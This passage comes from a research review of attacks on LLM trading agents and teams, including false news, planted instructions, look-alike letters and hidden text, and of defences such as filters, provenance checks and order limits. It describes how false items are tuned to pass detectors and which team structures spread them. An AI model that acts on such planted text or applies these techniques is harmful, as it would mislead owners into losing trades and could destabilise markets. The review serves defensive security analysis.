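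The choice of stocks and wording can also change these rates a lot. In a separate test on six stocks, a text in the vague-sentiment category changed 83% of the single agent's decisions and 97% of the debate's, compared with 38% and 20% in the main comparison. Adding a claim that the analysts had already agreed raised both figures to 100%. The star wasn't part of that test, and its 9% could be quite different with other stocks.

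### When a majority vote protects

In the main tests on their four simplified teams of three analysts, Na and colleagues attacked only one analyst at a time, so the other two still had genuine information.

To summarise the results, they devised a score for how much of a false signal should survive each structure:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+k}\,(1-p)$$

Here $k$ is the number of extra steps at which the team combines or revises reports before the decision, and $p$ is 1 if the team votes and 0 otherwise. If one agent decides directly from all the reports, $k$ is 0 and the score is 1. The score falls to 1/2 with one extra step and 1/3 with two. A vote always scores 0, on the assumption that the majority outvotes the misled analyst.

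The table compares the score with the targeted success rates for teams that used GPT-4.1.

| How the team decides | Score | Sell: false articles | Sell: planted instructions | Buy: false articles | Buy: planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0.7% | 1.6% | 44.2% | 51.2% |
| Analysts revise their reports, then one agent decides | 0.33 | 1.7% | 4.1% | 14.2% | 28.1% |
| Analysts report in sequence | 0.50 | 5.2% | 10.5% | 41.6% | 44.8% |
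| One agent decides from all the reports | 1 | 5.6% | 21.0% | 23.6% | 33.2% |

The score ranks the four structures perfectly for attacks meant to cause a sale, but the voting team goes from most resistant to least resistant when the attacks are meant to cause a purchase.

The reversal follows from majority voting. The attacker controls one of three votes and needs a second. On 44.6% of the days when the voting team wasn't already buying, at least one unaffected analyst voted to buy anyway, so one misled analyst could complete the majority. The false articles succeeded at almost exactly that rate. Votes to sell were presumably much rarer, so an analyst misled into voting to sell would have lacked a second vote. When the researchers attacked the news and social-media analysts together, attempts to trigger a purchase succeeded on 68.7% of days.

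A majority vote therefore protects a team only when the unaffected analysts agree on something other than what the attacker wants. This protection will often fail when the market is hard to read and the analysts are divided.

The structures also behaved differently with Qwen3, where the team whose analysts revised their reports was the most vulnerable to false articles, at 29.0% for sales and 85.4% for purchases. The purchase figure rests on only 48 days, because Qwen3 already bought on most of the others. The analysts may have adopted the misled colleague's conclusion instead of correcting it. All four teams still did better than a single Qwen3 agent across all purchase attacks combined.

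When averaged by structure, the score correlates strongly with the success rates, at 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen3. But each correlation is based on four data points, and Na and colleagues devised the score after seeing the results. Across all 240 combinations of model, structure, attack, target and asset, the correlation is only 0.18, so the score is a poor guide to any particular attack.

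None of these structures helps if the attacker controls the model that makes the final decision. When Na and colleagues compromised the risk manager in their larger team of models, the attack succeeded on at least 95% of days because no later step could overrule the risk manager's decision.

### How far a false post travels

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* follows a false signal through a team in more detail. Sua and colleagues recorded each model's numerical forecast for Apple with and without invented social media posts. They then averaged the difference over the $T$ days of the test:

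$$\text{belief shift} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(f_t^{\text{attack}} - f_t^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

A negative number means the posts made the forecasts more pessimistic. The researchers compared a single agent with two teams, each with analysts for social media, news and fundamentals. One team had a single coordinator, and the other had two who exchanged views before the trade. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how a month of entirely negative posts changed the return, in percentage points.

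| Share of social posts that were false | Single agent | One coordinator | Two coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −5.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 30% | −5.6 | −3.2 | −1.4 |
| 45% | −5.7 | −3.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | −6.2 | −4.3 | −2.4 |
| 75% | −5.4 | −4.4 | −1.4 |

The single agent suffered nearly all its losses at the lowest level of false posts, and adding more hardly increased them. The team with one coordinator needed about twice as many false posts before it lost much. The team with two coordinators lost less at every level.

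With 30% false posts, the social media analyst's average forecast fell by 1.08 in the first team, and the coordinator's fell by 0.54. Across all five levels, the coordinator's forecast moved by 42% to 53% as much as the analyst's. In the team with two coordinators, the final forecast moved by 37% to 41% as much. A plain average of three analysts, two of them unaffected, would pass on 33%. The coordinators therefore need not have recognised any post as false, since mixing in two other reports would reduce the effect at least as much.

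Coordinators didn't always reduce the effect, either. At all five levels, posts that were randomly good or bad made the social media analyst slightly more optimistic and raised the coordinator's forecast even further. At the 30% level, the analyst's forecast rose by 0.16 and the coordinator's by 0.27.

Sua and colleagues argue that adding more stocks or months would mainly reduce the uncertainty and wouldn't change how false signals spread. That seems too optimistic, because a coordinator weighs the false posts against genuine news and fundamentals, which vary by company and month. Na and colleagues found large differences between assets under the same attack.

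### Why the three studies reach different conclusions

Wang and Saxena recommend the star structure and warn against debate. Na and colleagues conclude that no structure is inherently robust, while Sua and colleagues find that a well-chosen structure can reduce the attack's effect. These conclusions are compatible once we consider which models read the false text and what the final model received.

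In the studies by Na and colleagues and Sua and colleagues, the attack reached one analyst while the others kept clean sources, so exchanging views could bring in genuine information. The team with two coordinators did well. The GPT-4.1 team whose analysts revised their reports also did well when the attack was meant to cause a purchase. In Wang and Saxena's star arrangement, all three analysts read the same contaminated feed, and the debaters presumably did too. Debate adds no new information when every model has read the same false story, so it's not surprising that it failed there.

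The star did well despite that shared feed, so the summary before the trade is the most likely reason. Na and colleagues tested a similar design in which one agent decides directly from all the reports, without a separate aggregator. It did much worse than the star against some attacks. False articles and planted instructions succeeded up to 33.2% of the time with GPT-4.1 and up to 86.0% with Qwen3, though the Qwen3 figure comes from only 45 days. The comparison is loose because the models, texts and counting rules also differed.

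Adding analysts helps most if they use different sources, and five models reading one feed may be little better than one. A summary step may help even with a shared feed, but the evidence comes from one test on eight stocks. A real attacker who posts the same story on news sites and social media could reach several analysts at once, which would remove much of the protection seen in the other two studies.

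### Systems that rarely trade

A program that always answers "hold" would be useless for trading, but its attack success rate would be 0% because no false story could change its decision.

In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) may have found a milder version of this. They tested 12 models on cryptocurrency trading, first with genuine price histories and then with three manipulated versions, which contained random noise, false breakouts, or false signals aimed at common trading strategies. None of the tests involved false news. They scored each model out of 100 based on its return, risk, share of winning trades and largest loss.

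Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34 on all four versions (the abstract gives eight of 13). Yuan and colleagues think the manipulated signals had little to influence because these models hardly traded, or bought once and held. They consider this more likely than robustness, but they infer it from the flat scores and don't report how often each model traded.

The other five models scored higher overall and appear to have traded more actively. Gemma3-27B scored best on genuine prices, at 62.7, but fell to 34.2 when the researchers added noise. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 stayed near 47 on every version, so a steady score doesn't always mean inactivity. None of these scores is very precise, because the benchmark has only six cryptocurrency tasks.

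The same concern applies to the voting team that Na and colleagues tested. It chose to hold on 96% of days without adversarial headlines, so its near-perfect resistance to sell attacks partly reflects how rarely it traded.

Wang and Saxena's check on clean trading rates rules out a large difference in activity between the star and the single agent. They also put the star's false-positive rate, the share of normal decisions that a defence wrongly blocks, at roughly zero, but they base that figure on eight clean decisions, seven of them holds. None of those tests shows whether the star would act on a genuine report of an executive's arrest. If its trader ignores the false report because the summary sounds uncertain, it may well ignore a true one for the same reason. Testing this would require giving the star genuine breaking news that should change a trade and counting how often it responds.

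## Do input filters or limits on orders stop the attack?

Input filters can undo some invisible edits, but they are much less effective against false news. Limits on orders reduce how much a wrong trade can lose, but they do not prevent the wrong decision. Most of the studies covered so far tested many attacks and few defences, so parts of the argument for each defence are based on how it works rather than on test results. All the existing tests of these defences used simulations or historical data.

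| Where it acts | Defence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Reversing look-alike letters | Tested, on the letters it was built for |
| Text | Removing hidden text | Partly tested, in scraping software |
| Text | Blocking items that read like false news | Proposed |
| Market data | Comparing news with price history | Partly tested, in one 60-day run |
| Source | Signed filings, provenance, independent feeds | Proposed |
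| Order | Fixed limits outside the model | Partly tested, but not on single wrong trades |
| Order | More evidence for larger trades | Proposed |
| Order | Human approval | In use, with no measured effect on false news in these studies |

### Cleaning the text

Rizvani and colleagues' cleaning module runs just before the pipeline matches a headline to a company. It replaces Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble, using the attack's substitution list in reverse. In the researchers' tests, it undid every substitution and took less than 0.1 seconds per headline. They report no trading simulation with the module, but if it restores the original headline exactly, the model gets the same text as in the clean run and should make the same trades.

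A perfect score is unsurprising when the attack and the defence use the same list of look-alike characters. Other characters also resemble Latin letters, and the module ignores any that aren't on its list. A longer list would catch more of them but could damage genuine headlines, because some look-alikes have ordinary uses. The researchers found a real headline about J.P. Morgan containing a punctuation mark that a module with too broad a list would have turned into a letter.

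An owner could instead flag any company name that mixes two alphabets, which rarely happens in genuine English headlines. But the pipeline would then need a way to recover the headline, because discarding it would remove the news from the day's average, which is the attack's goal.

The module does nothing about hidden text. Rizvani and colleagues point out that common methods for extracting only the text a browser would display miss some of the ways a web page can hide text. They suggest that news vendors store both the page's code and the page as displayed, so that somebody can compare the two. Software could also read the headline from an image of the page, although they cite research that found this unreliable too. They recommend combining text cleaning with a model that can raise an alarm or block a trade when a headline looks manipulated.

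Neither kind of cleaning affects false news.

### Can a filter recognise false news?

Many existing filters look for instructions. Wang and Saxena discuss several, including StruQ and Jatmo, which train a model to keep to its task when the text it reads contains commands. Such methods may well help against planted instructions, though Wang and Saxena didn't try them on their trading agent. Filters that look for instructions have nothing to detect in a false report that a chief executive has been arrested, because the report contains no commands.

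They also argue that no filter can reliably recognise such a report from its text alone. A filter can be written as a function $D(x)$ that equals 1 if it blocks the text $x$ and 0 if it lets it through. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of false items that it blocks, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine items that it blocks. The same sentence about an arrest at Halden Tools could be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, and $D$ would return the same value on both days. If false and genuine reports have the same wording overall, any filter must block the same share of each, so its TPR equals its FPR.

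The same reasoning works when the two kinds of text differ somewhat. By a standard result in statistics,

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le d$$

where $d$ measures how much the wording of false reports differs from that of genuine ones. It is 0 if the two are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. With $d = 0.2$, for example, a filter that wrongly blocks 5% of genuine items can catch at most 25% of false ones.

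The argument depends on the size of $d$ for real news, which Wang and Saxena didn't measure. Their evidence is the wording test, in which the arrest story needed a named authority and a sign of urgency to work. They fairly point out that genuine breaking news has the same features, so a filter that blocked stories with those features would block real news too. But the test measured an agent's reactions, not how closely false reports resemble real ones.

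There is some evidence that $d$ is above zero. Liu and colleagues write that small changes to a figure or a cause often leave traces that a detector can find, which is why *AutoRedTrader* rewrites rejected items. A text filter would probably catch some careless false news, and might catch absurd claims, such as a drug ruling about an oil company. The rewriting step also shows the limit of this defence, since an attacker who can test items against a similar filter needs to publish only those that pass.

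The argument is also limited, as Wang and Saxena acknowledge, to filters that examine one item and nothing else. A filter that can look up a company filing or compare several outlets has information that isn't in the item, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

Even a good text filter would block a lot of genuine news, because false items are presumably rare. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 urgent items, of which 10 are false, and a filter catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It catches 9 false items and lets one through. It also blocks about 50 of the 990 genuine items. The share of blocked items that are actually false is

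$$\frac{10 \times 0.90}{10 \times 0.90 + 990 \times 0.05} = \frac{9}{58.5} \approx 15\%$$

These invented rates are optimistic. A filter that reacted only to urgent wording might flag 90% of both genuine and false items, blocking 891 genuine ones to catch the same 9 false ones.

The filter blocks 5.5 genuine items for each false one, so it is worth using only if acting on a false item costs more than 5.5 times what the agent earns from a genuine one. For a fast trader who makes money from breaking news, the filter could lose more money than it saves. An amateur whose agent gains nothing from urgent headlines loses little by blocking them, and might do better to stop giving them to the agent at all.

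The filter would be more useful if it sent flagged items for a second check instead of blocking them. In the example, a person or another program would have to verify about 59 items instead of 1,000.

### Comparing the news with past prices

*AutoRedTrader* tests a defence that uses market data. Before each decision, the agent receives a short summary of how Bitcoin has been trading, which software computes from 30-day windows of past prices. The summary includes the daily return, the volatility over five days, the largest fall over 20 days and the gap between short-term and long-term trends. The software also looks for earlier windows that resemble the current one and reports how the price moved after them.

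The summary uses only data from before the decision and doesn't classify news items as true or false. Liu and colleagues intend it to make the agent more cautious about stories that conflict with recent prices.

| Result under attack | No defence | With price history |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved items that were planted | 69.00% | 41.66% |
| Days with a changed decision | 16 of 60 (26.67%) | 11 of 60 (18.33%) |
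| Return over 60 days | 22.27% | 32.26% |

The improvement of five days is weak evidence that the defence works. Even with independent days, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 27% of the time if the defence had no effect.

It is also unclear how the defence worked. The agent receives the summary just before it chooses a trade, so it is not obvious why the defence would reduce the number of planted items it retrieves. Perhaps the summaries stay in its memory and affect later searches. If the agent retrieved five items a day, it read about 207 planted items without the defence and 125 with it. That comes to 7.7 changed decisions per 100 planted items without the defence and 8.8 with it. The defence may therefore have kept false items away from the agent without making it better at judging the ones it read.

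Liu and colleagues didn't report a run of the defended agent on clean news, so we don't know whether the defence worsens trading when there is no attack. The higher return is weak evidence that it doesn't, because most of the attacked agents earned more than the clean run. A clean run would also show how often the summary changes decisions by itself. If the researchers compared the defended agent's decisions with the undefended agent's decisions on clean news, the summary may have caused some of the 11 changes. The defence would then have resisted the attack better than it appears to.

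The historical comparisons probably used little data as well. Liu and colleagues had two months of Bitcoin data, which contain only about 30 different 30-day windows, most of which overlap heavily.

Past prices, like the indicators in GPT-4o's prompt, can't show whether a sudden event happened. News of a real surprise conflicts with the recent trend too, so an agent that distrusts all news that conflicts with the trend will ignore some of the most important true news.

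Waiting to see how the market reacts wouldn't solve this either. Share prices rose sharply when the false report of a tariff pause spread in April 2025, so an agent that used the price as confirmation would have concluded that the report was true.

### Signed filings and independent sources

It is better to check an event against a source outside the feed. Wang and Saxena propose letting an agent act only on claims that the company itself has signed, such as those in EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings. The agent would then ignore an anonymous post about a takeover at Halden Tools, because it would find no filing from Halden. A signature proves who published a claim but not that the claim is true, so a dishonest company could still deceive the agent.

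Some of the most effective false stories would be easy to check in this way. A story about an insider buying shares changed 78% of decisions in Wang and Saxena's tests, and American insiders generally have to report such purchases to the SEC within two business days. But the agent would have to wait for the report. Companies generally have four business days to disclose major events, and the price will usually have moved by then. Other stories can't be checked against a company filing. The agent would need to check the rumour about export controls, for example, with the government.

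The other proposal is to require agreement between independent feeds. Suppose each of $k$ feeds carries a particular false story with probability $q$. If the feeds obtain their news independently, the probability that all of them carry it is

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ agree}) = q^k$$

With three independent feeds and $q = 10\%$, the probability is 0.1%. If all three copy the same post, it stays at 10%.

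Several posts in one feed are usually closer to the second case, because one person can publish them all. Wang and Saxena's staged-agreement texts didn't even need separate posts. An agent that counts mentions would treat both as confirmation.

Reports from well-known outlets aren't necessarily independent. A rule requiring two reputable outlets would have accepted the false tariff report, which both CNBC and Reuters carried. The agent would have to trace each report to its origin and count the distinct origins, but many feeds may not supply the provenance records needed to do this.

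Rizvani and colleagues recommend that vendors record the source and retrieval time of every headline. These records would mostly help after an attack, by showing which channel the headline came through. They would prevent a trade only if the system checked them before acting.

Wang and Saxena's experiments did not include signed filings or independent feeds, and few systems seem to use them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reviewed 15 academic trading designs, none of which describes both provenance and a check against other sources. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found a similar gap among 26 agents and broker interfaces for trading options, none of which authenticates its text sources.

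Both checks cause delays because genuine news often appears in one place first. As with slower reasoning models, the delay matters much less for an agent that trades once a day.

### Limits on the order

A limit on position size restricts how much the agent can trade on a false story, but doesn't prevent it from being fooled. In Wang and Saxena's tests, false good news led the agent to spend about $16,000 of its $20,000. If the stock then fell by 10%, the account would lose $1,600. If purchases based on a single unverified item were capped at 5% of the $20,000, the agent could buy only $1,000 of stock and would lose $100 from the same fall.

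An attacker can publish more than one item, so the owner also needs a limit on the total. Let $B$ be the money available, $c$ the largest share of it that one item may commit, $C$ the largest share that all unverified items together may commit, and $r$ the fall in price. After $n$ false items,

$$\text{loss} \le r\,B\,\min(nc,\,C)$$

With a 5% limit on each item, ten false items could still lead the agent to buy $10,000 of stock and lose $1,000. A total limit of 15% reduces the loss to $300. The limits also reduce the profit from true but unverified news in the same proportion.

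Limits on order size do not help when false bad news leads the agent to cancel a purchase, because there is no order to shrink. A limit on sales would reduce the damage from false bad news about a stock the agent owns, but it would also slow the agent's exit when the bad news is true.

Wang and Saxena propose a more flexible version in which larger trades need better evidence. An agent might be allowed to commit 2% of its money based on one unverified report, 10% if an independent source agrees, and more only with a company filing. They also suggest smaller positions when confidence in the claim is low. The confidence score would have to come from outside the model, since O3 became more confident when hidden text misled it. Conservative mode already requires more confidence before a trade, but it had little effect on planned purchases. Wang and Saxena haven't tested either measure, but they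 expect owners to adopt these two first because neither needs new infrastructure.

Limits are more dependable when ordinary code enforces them. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) provides some evidence from a test of trading rules on language-model agents, although the test concerned market conduct rather than false news. Anthropic's Sonnet model had to continuously offer to buy and sell. With no controls, its orders traded against each other in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. A program that checked the orders blocked all such trades.

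Sonnet completed about 15% fewer trades under the strictest version of that program, which also limited the agent's combined orders. The program's success against misconduct doesn't extend to false news. A program can recognise a self-trade from the orders alone, but an order prompted by a false story looks like any other, which is also why brokers' existing checks let it through.

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a fuller set of limits for an agent that bets on future events. Code checks each order against limits on the size of one trade, the total of all positions and the total bet on the same event. The limit on each event would be especially useful against several false posts about one story. The code also closes positions that have lost too much and stops opening new ones when the account has fallen too far from its peak, but these two rules act only after the account has lost money.

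An owner could use a language model to turn a written policy, such as "no more than 10% in any stock", into these rules. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, warns that this adds unpredictability to a control that is meant to be predictable. It would be safer for a person to check the resulting rule once and then leave it fixed.

Wang and Saxena ran the most direct test of limits against a false headline, using a simulated market in which the agents' own orders moved the price. When 400 agents sold their whole positions after one fake headline, the market crashed in every run. The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks didn't start in any of 300 headline runs. The crash disappeared when they added automatic halts that didn't wait for a language model, or hard loss limits outside the model. This is good evidence that such controls can protect a market from many agents at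 once. The simulation didn't measure how much they would save one deceived owner whose order is too small to move the price.

Limits on size can also miss the real risk when an agent trades options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, and whoever sells the option must buy them if asked. Suppose an agent sells a put at $100 a share, buys another at $95 as protection, and receives a net $1 a share. The most it can lose is

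$$(100 - 95 - 1) \times 100 = \$400$$

If a false or one-sided report persuades the agent to leave out the protective option, and it still receives $1 a share, the maximum loss becomes

$$(100 - 1) \times 100 = \$9{,}900$$

The agent still trades one main contract with the same view of the stock, so a limit on the number of contracts wouldn't block the order. Wang and Saxena, who give this example, recommend calculating the largest possible loss and enforcing a limit on it before sending the order. Of the 22 options systems they examined that can place orders, 10 enforce some limit outside the model, but only 4 enforce a maximum loss. They scored the systems from code and documentation and didn't attack them.

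Human approval prevents the loss only if the person refuses the order. None of the main attack experiments included someone who could refuse, so they don't measure how often approval works. In the options survey, 17 of the 26 systems can trade with no mandatory human step. One broker, tastytrade, requires a trial run before each order, but the same agent can request the trial and confirm the order within 60 seconds, so no person has to review the order. Options also make approval harder, since few people can check a claim about an option's volatility by glancing at a price chart.

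### How to compare defences fairly

The attack success rate with a filter in place means little unless the researchers also report how much genuine news the filter blocks, since a filter that blocked every item would reduce the rate to zero. Most filters have an adjustable threshold, and a stricter setting catches more false items but also blocks more genuine ones. Comparing two filters is fair only when both block the same share of genuine news. The figures below are invented.

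| Filter | Attack success at its original setting | Genuine items blocked at that setting | Attack success when each blocks 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 20% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 2% | 25% |

Filter A seems twice as good at the original settings, but B is clearly better once both block 5% of genuine items.

Wang and Saxena have designed a test harness, a program that compares defences by running them all under the same conditions. It places each defence between the news feed and their reference agent, replays their attack texts, and records how many decisions still change. It then runs the agent on clean data and counts how often the defence interferes. Repeating both tests at different thresholds produces a curve of attack success against false positives.

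The harness includes an example defence with three stages. Suppose a report arrives that the chief executive of Halden Tools has been arrested. First, a text filter flags the urgent wording. The second stage checks the company's name, the agent's market data and any other sources, then gives the report a trust score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.2, the last stage might let the agent change its position by only a fifth of the usual limit. Wang and Saxena describe this design but give no results for it.

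They give two reference points. The undefended agent has an attack success rate of 61.7% and no false positives, while the star pipeline has 9.5% and roughly none. They would count a text filter as a real improvement on the star if it halved attack success while blocking no more than 5% of genuine news. This makes sense only if the filter halves the star's 9.5%, because halving the undefended agent's rate would leave it at about 31%, which is worse than the star on both measures.

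The planned test for false positives is too small to support a 5% standard. It uses the clean news for only 15 stocks on one day. If a defence made no mistakes on 15 independent cases, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 18%:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

(This is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.) To rule out a rate above 5%, researchers would need at least 59 independent cases with no mistakes. Those cases should include genuine urgent news, as in a fair test of the star.

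Researchers also need to state whether they count items or decisions. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of genuine urgent items and its errors are independent, an agent that is sent ten such items a day will lose at least one on about 40% of days.

The harness's measure of attack success would also understate the benefit of limits on orders. Any change in the number of shares counts as a success, so a purchase that a limit cuts from $16,000 to $1,000 still counts in full. That limit could reduce the possible loss by more than 90% without any improvement in measured attack success. To show this benefit, the harness would have to report how much money each false item moved, on the same days and at the same false-positive rate.
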